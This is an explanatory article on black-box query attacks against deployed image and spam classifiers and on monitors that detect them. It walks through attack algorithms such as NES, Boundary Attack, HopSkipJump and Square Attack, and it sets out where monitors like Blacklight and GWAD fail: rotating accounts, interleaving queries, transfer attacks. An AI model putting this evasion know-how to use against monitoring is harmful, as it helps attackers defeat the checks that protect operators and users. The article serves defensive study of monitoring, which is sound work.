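# Query Attacks on Deployed Classifiers and Whether Divergence from Training Data Reveals Them

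## What does it mean to attack a deployed classifier by querying it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and an image classifier may choose among a thousand kinds of object. Most current image and text classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them on many correctly labeled examples, adjusting each network's weights until its answers mostly match the labels. Once a company deploys a classifier, in an email service or behind a paid web interface, anyone who can submit inputs and see the outputs can experiment on it.

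In a query attack, the attacker searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong, choosing each query based on the classifier's earlier answers. The search can take thousands of queries, all of which pass through the operator's machines. This gives the operator a chance to notice the attack, either because the queries look unlike the classifier's training data or because they look too much like one another. A monitor built to detect one of these signals can miss the other.

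### What a classifier's accuracy covers

Developers measure accuracy on examples that they kept out of training. These usually come from the same distribution of inputs as the training data, called the training distribution and written P. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten categories, and it labelled 92% of the test pictures correctly. That figure is an average over P, so the network should mislabel about 8 in 100 new pictures from P. The figure doesn't predict the error rate on pictures from another source, or on pictures that somebody picked because the classifier fails on them.

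Finding an input that a classifier mislabels is easy. Chen and colleagues point out that at an error rate of 8%, a person who submits random CIFAR-10 pictures should find a mistake after about 13 tries. This works equally well against any other defence, and the queries look like ordinary traffic because the pictures are ordinary. Most attackers, though, want the classifier to mislabel a particular picture or email.

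That narrower goal leads to the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the classifier errs although the correct label has not changed. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an input x. In the usual formal definition, an altered input x′ has to meet two conditions:

1. d(x, x′) < ε: by some measure of distance d, the altered input lies closer to the original than a small limit ε.
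2. f(x′) ≠ f(x): the classifier gives the two inputs different labels.

The second condition compares two of the classifier's answers and does not involve the true label, so the definition works only if ε is small enough that the true label cannot have changed. A photo of a dog, for example, still shows a dog after its pixels are faintly altered. Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.05 in their experiments, so no pixel value could change by more than 5% of its full range. A classifier can be highly accurate and still have many adversarial examples, because inputs with such contrived alterations are so rare under P that errors on them barely affect its average accuracy.

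### What the attacker can see and do

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the network's weights, and can compute which change to an input pushes the classifier towards a mistake. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and read the results, but knows little or nothing else. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design or data similar to the training data. Query attacks are black-box attacks, which NIST considers the most practical kind because they need only the interface that every customer uses.

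Some services return a score for each category ("spam, 0.83"), and others return only the winning label. An attacker can use scores to tell whether a small change helped, even when the label stays the same. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest attacks that read scores can succeed with dozens of queries, while attacks that read only labels need thousands. An operator can withhold or blur the scores, which is partly why Chen and colleagues regard the label-only setting as more realistic.

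Spam filters are an everyday target of query attacks. A spammer cannot inspect a large email provider's filter, but can open a mailbox there, send messages to it and see which folder each one lands in. This is a label-only interface with two labels. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is an average over arriving mail and doesn't show how long one determined sender would have to rewrite a message to get it through. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* had human subjects rework a spam template by hand to get it past a learned filter. Adding a little noise to the filter made them significantly worse at this, and the effect lasted. The distance condition is looser for email, since the spammer can change any number of characters as long as the message still conveys its pitch.

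There is little evidence about how often real attackers run the systematic searches that researchers study. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation methods. The study covered one product and only cases where the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any search that ended in a confident misclassification. Most of what researchers know about query attacks still comes from attacks that they ran themselves.

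Research papers usually assume that the defender sees every query and every output but does not know which attack method is in use, or whether there is an attack at all. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, add that storage is finite, so the defender wipes the record of past queries every day or two. The attacker is assumed to be able to send a great many queries. The papers disagree mainly about accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something of value, such as a valid credit card or phone number, and that the operator cancels an account on detecting an attack, so they measure a defence by the number of accounts an attacker uses up. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker holds many accounts and internet addresses and continues from the next one after a cancellation, so any monitor that examines accounts one by one is rather weak. Lee, Fang and Chang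 (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, also let the attacker hide the attack queries among harmless ones.

The literature uses "adaptive" in two senses. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), an adversary can "adaptively query the model", meaning that each query depends on earlier answers. NIST uses "adaptive attacks" for attacks that account for the defences in place. Lee and colleagues use the word both ways. An attack can be adaptive in the first sense but not the second, and a monitor that catches every such attack may still fail against somebody who knows how it works. It is clearer to use "query attack" for a search that reacts to the classifier's answers, and "monitor-aware attacker" for a person who also knows of the detector and tries to avoid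 it.

### Attacks that send no queries

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, builds an adversarial example against it with full white-box knowledge, and sends only the finished example to the real system. This can work because two networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues write that their approach, which watches the sequence of queries, "by definition" cannot detect such attacks. The same limit applies to every query monitor, because the search happens on the attacker's own computer and the target receives a single input.

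Transfer attacks can work well. In the same paper, an ordinary network mislabelled 7.8% of unaltered pictures but 73.8% of pictures altered to fool a different network. The test favoured the attacker, because both networks had learned from the same training set. Training the target on adversarial examples from several other networks cut the 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error on unaltered pictures to 14.6%. This partial remedy depends on how developers train the classifier, not on monitoring.

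The boundary between the two kinds of attack is not sharp. Some attackers build the substitute model by sending inputs to the target and recording its answers, and the operator receives those queries. Attackers can also search at length where the defender cannot see them. According to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*, the criminal site AVCheck let customers test malware against many antivirus engines before releasing it, without raising alarms, until the FBI and the Dutch and Finnish police took the site offline. So a lack of alerts from a query monitor is weak evidence that nobody is working on an attack.

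### Drift, bursts and searches

Traffic to a deployed classifier changes for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as new slang, a service's expansion into another country, or better phone cameras. This natural drift can make the classifier less accurate than it was when tested on the old inputs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until somebody supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks in production. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, notes that inputs or predictions can also shift with no loss of performance.

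A benign burst can occur when a customer connects a security camera to an image classifier and submits a long run of nearly identical frames. Each frame may be an ordinary picture of a kind well represented in the training data, but the frames are unusually similar to one another. Lee and colleagues warn that monitors that look for similar queries may flag such a burst. They also propose a way to distinguish it from an attacker's search, based on the fact that an attacker's next query depends on the classifier's last answer, while the camera keeps filming whatever is in front of it.

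*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three characteristics of hostile changes in traffic. Only malicious inputs change, the change depends on the particular classifier deployed because the attacker has probed it, and the attacker intends the change to make that classifier fail. This definition is clear but hard to apply as a test, because an operator without correct labels can't check which inputs are malicious or whether accuracy has dropped. The change's dependence on the deployed classifier is therefore the characteristic an operator has the best hope of using.

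Natural drift tends to set off an alarm for queries unlike the training data, and a burst tends to set off one for queries too similar to one another. An attacker's search may set off either or both, and the person who submits thirteen random pictures sets off neither.

### How a monitor judges traffic

The simplest defense, examining each input on its own and rejecting adversarial ones, has worked poorly. NIST cites work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and later work that found such detection to be as hard as building a robust classifier. The alternative is to judge queries together. A query window is a block of consecutive queries, from one or more accounts, that the monitor judges as a unit. The benign reference is a stored sample of training data or known ordinary traffic with which the monitor compares new queries. The choice between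 the two matters because training data and ordinary traffic may not closely resemble each other.

There are two families of monitor. A divergence monitor raises an alarm when a query window differs statistically from the benign reference. A history monitor, an approach the literature calls stateful detection, stores past queries and raises an alarm when new ones are suspiciously related to them, most often because they are too close. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a divergence monitor that tests whether the most recent k inputs came from a distribution other than P. The monitor is meant to catch both benign and malicious deviations, and an alarm does not tell the operator which kind occurred.

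A monitor's task gets harder as the attack makes up less of the window. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, give this a precise form. Their subject is a different offence, copying a language model through its interface, but the definitions carry over. If benign queries follow a distribution P_b and attack queries a distribution P_a, a mixed window follows

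(1 − ρ) P_b + ρ P_a,

where ρ, the attack share, is the fraction of queries that belong to the attack. With their windows of 1,500 queries, a share of 5% means 75 attack queries among 1,425 innocent ones. The share depends on how the operator cuts the traffic. A thousand attack queries from one account fill that account's window completely (ρ = 1), while the same thousand, scattered over many accounts in a window of 100,000, come to 1%.

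Two rates describe a monitor's performance. The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of windows containing attack queries, that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign queries or windows that it flags. Both are needed because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Liu and colleagues therefore set a limit on the false-positive rate, then ask how high the detection rate can be within that limit.

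Detection rates also differ in what they count. Li and colleagues distinguish the share of attacks that a monitor detects before they succeed from the share of an attack's individual queries that it flags, which they call coverage. The history monitor of Chen and colleagues raised an average of 288 alarms during label-only attacks of about 14,700 queries. That is ample to detect the attacks, but it amounts to only about 2% of the queries, because the monitor clears its memory after each alarm and then needs 50 stored queries before it can raise the next. If the attacker loses an account at every alarm and new accounts cost money, 288 alarms are a serious expense. But if accounts are free and progress carries over from one to the next, the attacker still gets answers to the other 98% of the queries.

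False-positive rates have the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues set their alarm threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would raise an alarm if they arrived as queries in random order, and they acknowledge that a real deployment may need a lower rate. A random stream of training pictures does not include benign bursts of similar images, such as those from a security camera, so the 0.1% does not cover them. On a service with a million benign queries a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms if the rate is per query, but fewer than one if it is per window of 1,500 queries.

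## How does an attacker use the answers to find an input the classifier gets wrong?

Suppose a mail filter gives every message a spam score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores above 0.70. A spammer doesn't know the limit, but can write a message with any score and check whether it reaches a mailbox. Messages with higher scores have a more aggressive sales pitch, so the spammer wants the highest score that still gets through. The spammer can search for it efficiently by bisection, sending a message that scores halfway between the highest score that has passed and the lowest that has been blocked, then repeating this with the smaller interval that remains.

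| Query | Score sent | Answer | The limit must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | delivered | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | blocked | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | delivered | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | delivered | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | blocked | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |
| 6 | 0.703125 | blocked | 0.6875 and 0.703125 |
| 7 | 0.6953 | delivered | 0.6953 and 0.7031 |
| 8 | 0.6992 | delivered | 0.6992 and 0.7031 |
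| 9 | 0.7012 | blocked | 0.6992 and 0.7012 |
| 10 | 0.7002 | blocked | 0.6992 and 0.7002 |

After ten messages the spammer knows the limit to within 0.001. Trying scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on would have taken about 700 messages. None of the ten looks odd on its own, since an ordinary newsletter could easily score 0.69. But messages four to ten all score within about 0.03 of one another, and the spammer chose each of them based on the earlier answers.

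The search would be much shorter if the filter also reported how far each message was from the limit. For the first message, at 0.5, the filter would report "0.20 below the limit", and the spammer would know after one query that the limit is 0.7. Real attacks also need fewer queries when the classifier returns numerical scores instead of yes-or-no answers, though the difference is less extreme.

### From one number to thousands

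The spammer in this example has one number to adjust. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203. With this many numbers, the limit is a surface instead of a single point. This surface, called the decision boundary, separates the inputs the classifier gives one label from those it gives another.

Bisection still works along any straight line through this space, so an attacker can start at a photo of a cat, pick a direction, and find the point where the label changes. In almost every direction, though, that point is far from the original photo. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that a line search in a random direction produces a misclassified picture, but the changes are plainly visible and orders of magnitude larger than those from a good attack. So most of the attacker's effort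 goes into finding a direction in which the boundary is close.

An attacker may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or want a particular one, such as "dog" for a photo of skiers (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks usually take many more queries.

### Estimating a gradient

The gradient of a score is the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the score fastest. A white-box attacker can calculate it, but a black-box attacker has to estimate it by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score responds. The simplest method is to nudge each number in the picture up and then down, one at a time. For a 299 × 299 color photograph, that takes 536,406 queries to estimate the direction of one small step.

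Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a general optimisation method called natural evolution strategies (NES) to reduce the number of queries needed. The attacker makes a batch of copies of the current picture, adds a different faint pattern of random noise to each, and queries them all. The attacker then averages the noise patterns, giving more weight to those that produced a higher score for the wanted label, and the average points roughly along the gradient. The attacker moves the picture a little in that direction, keeps it within the permitted distance ε of the original, and repeats the process with a new batch. They estimate that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks.

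Some attackers who can see scores use random search instead of estimating a gradient, a distinction drawn in *Random Logit Scaling*. They try a random change and keep it only if the correct label's score falls. The best-known example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), in which each query recolors one randomly placed square of the image. It uses squares because image networks process a picture through small square filters, so a square patch fully disturbs more filters than the same number of scattered pixels would. In their tests, using squares reduced the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

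### Following the decision boundary

The other main family of attacks starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and moves it towards the original. In the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the attacker wants a picture of a tiger cat that the network labels as a dalmatian, so they start with a photo of a dalmatian. In each round, the attacker tries a small random step along the boundary and then a small step towards the cat photo, keeping the change only if the label is still "dalmatian". The picture gradually turns into the cat while the label stays the same, and after around 10,000 queries people see only a cat.

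The Boundary Attack needs only the winning label, and it also works on networks with hidden gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the gradient almost vanish. A standard white-box attack failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples with changes not much larger than on ordinary networks.

Its weakness is waste, because a step that loses the label tells the attacker little and gets thrown away. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, puts those failures to use. Each round has three parts:

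1. Bisect between the current picture and the original until the candidate sits almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Query many slightly noisy copies of that candidate, and combine the noise patterns, adding those that kept the wanted label and subtracting those that lost it. The result points away from the boundary, into the region with the wanted label.
3. Step in that direction, then bisect back to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

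HopSkipJump therefore belongs partly to both families. It follows the boundary, but uses most of its queries to estimate a direction. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) put that share at 96.06% in *Mind the Gap*, with nearly all the rest used for bisection and similar line searches. In an attack of 5,000 queries, about 4,800 would be copies of the attacker's current candidate with slight noise added.

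In a more recent group of label-only attacks, the attacker looks for the best ray, the direction from the original picture in which the boundary is nearest. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this takes many queries because the attacker has to run a binary search, like the spammer's ten-message search, to learn the distance along each ray. The paper proposes using substitute models to find promising directions, which moves part of the search onto the attacker's own computer.

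### Why the queries have to stay close together

A gradient describes the classifier's behaviour at one point. Further away the boundary bends, and answers from there describe some other part of it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove a version of this for their own estimate. If θ is the angle between the true direction and the average estimated one, then

cos θ ≥ 1 − (9/8) · (Lδd / g)²

Here δ is the distance between the noisy copies and the candidate, d is the number of values in the picture, g is how steeply the score changes at the candidate, and L is how quickly that steepness can vary nearby. A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate, so the attacker wants the last term to be small. Because that term contains the product of δ and d, a picture with ten times as many values needs copies a tenth as far from the candidate to keep the same guarantee, all else equal.

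The noise can also be too small, because bisection never lands exactly on the boundary. If the noise is much smaller than the remaining distance to the boundary, nearly all the copies get the same label and the attacker learns almost nothing. A label-only attacker therefore has to send queries that are near one another and also near the boundary. An attacker who sees scores only needs queries that are near one another, since small changes to an input shift its score slightly even far from the boundary.

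This is the main reason an attacker needs more queries with labels alone than with scores. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, as in the spammer's search, and only when the two answers are about equally likely. Far from the boundary, one answer is more likely than the other, so an attacker without scores has to find the boundary first and return to it after every move.

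Ilyas and colleagues measured the difference on a single network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran targeted attacks with ε at 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries when the network returned scores for every category, and 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its score. With the label alone, the median was 2.7 million, more than 200 times the first figure. Their label-only method estimates a rough score by querying many random neighbours of a picture and counting how often the wanted label appears, so each estimate takes a batch of queries. It still succeeded on 90% of the pictures, compared with 99.2% with full scores. Later label-only attacks need fewer queries.

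### What the searches have cost

Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran two targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2019. NES needed about 325,200 queries on average and the Boundary Attack about 14,720, and both eventually succeeded every time. NES needed roughly 22 times as many queries largely because it was designed to use the classifier's scores and had to estimate them from labels.

More recently, Park and colleagues gave each attack 5,000 queries on the same pictures. HopSkipJump succeeded 99.5% of the time, NES 98.4% and the Boundary Attack 50.9%. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because the attacks were untargeted, NES could read scores, and the limit was on the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel.

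| Attack | Answers used | Task | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | all scores | targeted, ImageNet | median 11,550 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| NES | label only | targeted, ImageNet | median 2.7 million | Ilyas and colleagues |
| NES | label only | targeted, CIFAR-10 | average 325,200 | Chen, Carlini and Wagner |
| Boundary Attack | label only | targeted, CIFAR-10 | average 14,720 | Chen, Carlini and Wagner |
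| Square Attack | all scores | untargeted, ImageNet | average 73, median 11 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | label only | untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% succeed within 5,000 | Park and colleagues |

The Square Attack row is for ResNet-50, a widely used network. On VGG-16, the median was one query, meaning the attack's first pattern of changes fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. These attacks were untargeted, so confusing one breed of dog with another counted as a success. A typical untargeted Square Attack on these networks ends well before the history monitor of Chen, Carlini and Wagner has stored the 50 queries it needs.

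Published average query counts tend to make attacks look more efficient than they are. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as common practice to stop each attack at 10,000 queries, count it as failed if it has found nothing, and average only over the successes. The hard cases then count toward the failure rate but not the average. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that this can also make a better attack look worse, because its average includes the queries it spent on difficult images that its rivals abandoned.

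Label-only attacks now need fewer queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported that untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on small images succeeded about 70% of the time with 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to reach that rate. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) compared targeted attacks on budgets below 1,000 queries, because commercial services charge for queries and limit their rate. This doesn't mean that a typical targeted attack succeeds within that budget. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, still call the number of queries "prohibitive" and a major obstacle to practical use.

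Whether the number of queries is prohibitive depends on the service's price and rate limit. In 2019, Google Cloud Vision charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and accepted 1,800 a minute. At those rates, the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries would cost about $22 and take eight minutes, while the 325,200 for NES would cost nearly $490 and take three hours. Neither sum would deter a seriously motivated attacker, but needing thousands of queries for each altered picture makes it expensive to produce them in bulk.

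Attacks have also worked on commercial systems. Ilyas and colleagues got Cloud Vision to label a photo of skiers "dog" with 91% confidence, although the service returned scores for only some labels and published no list of the rest. They allowed a larger change than in their laboratory tests, with ε at 0.1. Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

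### How the queries move

The query distribution at step t, written Q_t, is the distribution from which a user draws query number t, given all the answers so far. An attacker's Q_t changes with every useful answer, which is a more exact way of putting the common phrase that an attacker "shifts the input distribution". For an ordinary customer, like the one with the security camera, Q_t hardly depends on the answers.

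In the spammer's search, Q_t is a single point, the midpoint of the remaining interval. The interval halves with each query, so query t lies within 1/2ᵗ of the limit. In an attack that estimates gradients, Q_t is a small cloud around the current candidate, x_t. Park and colleagues write each query in a round as x_t + u, where u is random noise drawn anew for each query. The centre of the cloud stays fixed while the attacker uses a whole batch of queries to make one estimate, then moves a short distance before the next batch.

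*AdvFlow* (2020) describes how NES defines a search distribution over inputs and adjusts the distribution's parameters so that inputs drawn from it come closer, on average, to fooling the classifier. NATTACK, a related attack, looks for a distribution around a picture from which the attacker can draw adversarial examples.

Where the cloud travels depends on the attack:

- In an untargeted attack by gradient estimation, the cloud starts around an ordinary picture and drifts towards the nearest stretch of boundary. The candidate never moves further than ε from that picture, so the whole search takes place in a tiny region.
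- In a targeted boundary attack, the first query can be an ordinary photo of a dalmatian and the last looks like an ordinary photo of a cat. In between come thousands of blends of the two, which resemble little in the training data. The queries start out ordinary, become strange, and end up looking ordinary again, though by then they are packed closely together against the boundary.
- The untargeted Boundary Attack starts from pure random noise, so its opening queries look nothing like photographs.
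- Square Attack makes almost the largest permitted change in its first query and keeps to that limit from then on, so there is no gradual drift. Successive queries differ mainly in one repainted square.

The attacker changes the mixture of queries that reaches the classifier, but not what other customers send or the training distribution P. The formula for a mixed window treats all attack queries as coming from one distribution, P_a, but for a search, P_a is the average of Q_t over the steps that fall inside the window. The spammer's scores range from 0.5 to 0.75 in a window that includes the first three messages, but only from 0.6875 to 0.71875 in one that includes the last seven. The same attacker can therefore produce a broad or a very narrow P_a, depending on the window.

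Q_t also depends on the classifier. If the operator lowered the filter's limit from 0.70 to 0.30, a spammer who started again would send messages scoring 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.28125 and so on, clustering around 0.30. The newsletters' scores would stay the same unless their writers noticed the change and began their own search.

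## How do attack queries differ from ordinary traffic?

A query attack has to send many inputs that lie close together, which ordinary customers rarely do. Several monitors look for this closeness, while others examine the direction in which each query differs from the last, how the classifier's scores change over time, or the pattern of distances between queries. Researchers first test such monitors on published attacks that have not been modified to evade them, so a high detection rate there is only a minimum requirement.

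### Queries too similar to earlier ones

The history monitor of Chen and colleagues judges each account separately. It handles a new picture in four steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The monitor measures the distance between this list and the list for every stored picture from the same account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average falls below a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and clears the account's history. The operator can cancel the account at once, or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm.
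4. Otherwise the monitor stores the new list and waits for the next picture.

Slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes many pixel values, even though a person still sees the same picture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures instead of using the simpler method of comparing pixels directly. Training pulled together the lists for a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and pushed the lists for two different pictures apart until they were a set distance from each other. The lists also take less storage than the pictures, and the operator doesn't have to keep customers' images.

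Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. With more neighbours, the operator can set a higher threshold for the same false-positive rate, which makes it harder for an attacker to stay above the threshold. But the monitor can't raise an alarm until it has stored that many queries, and the benefit levels off at about 50.

With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of the training pictures, the monitor raised an average of 6,377 alarms per successful NES attack and 288 per successful Boundary Attack. The monitor needs at least 51 queries from one alarm to the next, and these averages are almost exactly the number of queries divided by 51, so it raised an alarm nearly every time it could. The alarm counts therefore reflect the length of each attack and are a poor measure of how suspicious it looked. Still, the NES queries were much closer together than they needed to be to raise an alarm. If the monitor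 compared raw pixels, its threshold would be a distance of about 5.07, and the standard NES attack places its noisy copies only about 0.03 from the picture they surround.

Blacklight, the monitor of Li and colleagues, compares each query with stored queries from all accounts. Doing this pixel by pixel would be far too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million earlier ones, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

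1. It rounds every pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, in steps of 50, so most faint changes disappear.
2. It writes the picture as one long row of numbers and slides a window of 20 numbers along it, one place at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture yields 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It applies a hash function to each window. This turns the window into a random-looking number, and identical windows always give the same number. The operator mixes in a secret value so that outsiders can't compute the hashes themselves.
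4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint, and flags the picture if more than 25 of them match those of any earlier picture.

Two pictures that share most of their windows will also share most of their top 50 hashes. Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance of a flag when D of a picture's N windows differ from those of another:

chance of a flag ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50

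C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly picked windows are shared. If two CIFAR-10 pictures share a fifth of their windows, about 10 of the 50 hashes should match, and the chance of more than 25 matches is below one in a million. If they share nine-tenths, about 45 should match and a flag is nearly certain.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on each of four image tasks, and the Blacklight monitor flagged every attack before it succeeded. The first flag came after 2 to 7 queries on average, except for the Boundary Attack, which took 19 to 48. Blacklight flagged 62% to 95% of the queries in the Boundary Attack and at least 95% of those in the other attacks. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures. When the operator refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The refusals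 did not cause all of these failures, because in 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and task, more than half of the attacks failed to finish within 100,000 queries even without a monitor.

Li and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' monitor on CIFAR-10 by refusing the queries it flagged. The monitor flagged 1% to 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded, so it offers little protection where accounts are easy to replace.

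*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder again, but a much stronger one: CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text, tuned so that a picture and its altered copies produce nearly the same output. The monitor flags a query that is too similar to any single earlier query. It can then return the stored answer to that earlier query, which gives the attacker no new information.

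Across seven attacks and five image collections, this monitor caught 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, while Blacklight caught 49% and 50%. The difference is smaller in practice, because Blacklight usually flagged HopSkipJump after seven to nine queries. That counts as a miss under the five-query limit, but an attack that needs hundreds of queries has made little progress by the ninth.

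Blacklight's failure against the Boundary Attack on ImageNet photographs is more serious. It took 238 queries on average to flag the attack, and 4% of the attacks succeeded undetected. Monitors also need to flag short attacks quickly. Square Attack needed only 17 queries on average on CIFAR-10, and 28% of those attacks got past PIHA, a history monitor that compares short codes designed to stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. Blacklight and the newer monitor both flagged Square Attack at its second query.

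### The direction of each change

Park and colleagues look at how the queries change from one to the next. For three consecutive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, the successive changes are δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂. Delta Similarity is the cosine of the angle between these changes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

An attacker who estimates a gradient produces very regular values. Suppose the attacker sends three noisy copies of a candidate picture x, using independent noise patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃. Then

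δ₁ = (x + u₂) − (x + u₁) = u₂ − u₁

δ₂ = (x + u₃) − (x + u₂) = u₃ − u₂

In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise patterns drawn in the same way have nearly the same length, written |u|, and are nearly at right angles. Park and colleagues give a bound for patterns whose entries are all +1 or −1. In d dimensions, the chance that the cosine between two patterns exceeds √(2 ln d / d) in size is at most 2/d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with d = 3,072, the cosine is smaller than 0.073 more than 99.9% of the time. The products of different patterns are therefore close to zero, which leaves

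δ₁ · δ₂ = u₂·u₃ − |u₂|² − u₁·u₃ + u₁·u₂ ≈ −|u|²

|δ₁|² = |u₂|² + |u₁|² − 2 u₁·u₂ ≈ 2|u|²

The squared length of δ₂ is also about 2|u|², so

Delta Similarity ≈ −|u|² / (√2|u| · √2|u|) = −0.5

The value is negative because the first change adds u₂ and the second takes it away again.

NES gives a different value because it sends noise in opposite pairs: x + u₁, x − u₁, x + u₂, x − u₂ and so on. The first change is −2u₁ and the second is u₁ + u₂. Their dot product is about −2|u|², and their lengths are 2|u| and √2|u|, so the cosine is −2 / (2√2), or about −0.707. Every other set of three consecutive queries in the batch gives the same value.

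Bisection produces a third pattern, in which Delta Similarity is 1 or −1. All its queries lie on one straight line, so consecutive changes point either the same way or in opposite directions. Park and colleagues found that most Delta Similarity values for HopSkipJump, which combines bisection with noisy copies, fell at −0.5, 1 and −1.

A value near −0.5 isn't suspicious in itself. The same algebra applies to three unrelated photographs drawn from P if u₁, u₂ and u₃ are each photograph's difference from the average photograph, so the average value should again be around −0.5. But photographs differ widely in contrast, and neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so these differences vary in length and aren't reliably at right angles to each other. Individual values therefore scatter widely. Park and colleagues found this scatter for ordinary test pictures, while the attacks produced narrow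 spikes.

The GWAD detector looks for these spikes. It calculates Delta Similarity for every three consecutive queries and sorts the latest 256 values into a histogram with 201 bins. A small neural network, trained on histograms from ordinary traffic and from six known attacks, then predicts whether an attack is under way.

Park and colleagues trained GWAD on attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier, then tested it on two other classifiers, one of them for ImageNet photographs. It detected each of the six attacks at least 99.4% of the time. It also detected 100% of the queries from two attacks absent from its training. GWAD was less reliable at identifying which attack was used, because some attacks produce spikes in the same places. For example, it flagged all the SimBA sequences on CIFAR-10 but identified only 5.6% of them as SimBA.

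In the same tests, Blacklight's detection rate for the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 was 24%, compared with 99.98% for GWAD. Wang and colleagues found that Blacklight first flagged this attack on CIFAR-10 after about three queries, so the low rate mostly reflects later queries that Blacklight missed, rather than attacks that went entirely undetected.

GWAD is slower to start because it needs 258 queries to fill its histogram, by which time a typical untargeted Square Attack has already succeeded. It also relies on the attacker's queries arriving consecutively. If other customers' queries come in between, the changes from one query to the next no longer follow the derivation above.

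### Scores that depend on earlier scores

Lee and colleagues published a monitor in June 2026 that also uses the classifier's answers as evidence. Its first phase resembles Blacklight, with coarser rounding and more randomness, and groups similar queries. Once a group contains 15 queries, the second phase checks whether their scores are related over time.

The monitor takes the label the classifier gave the first query in the group, then lists the classifier's score for that label on every query in order. If a camera is sending similar frames, the scores should vary around a constant level. If an attacker is altering a picture to change its label, the scores should shift as the attack progresses.

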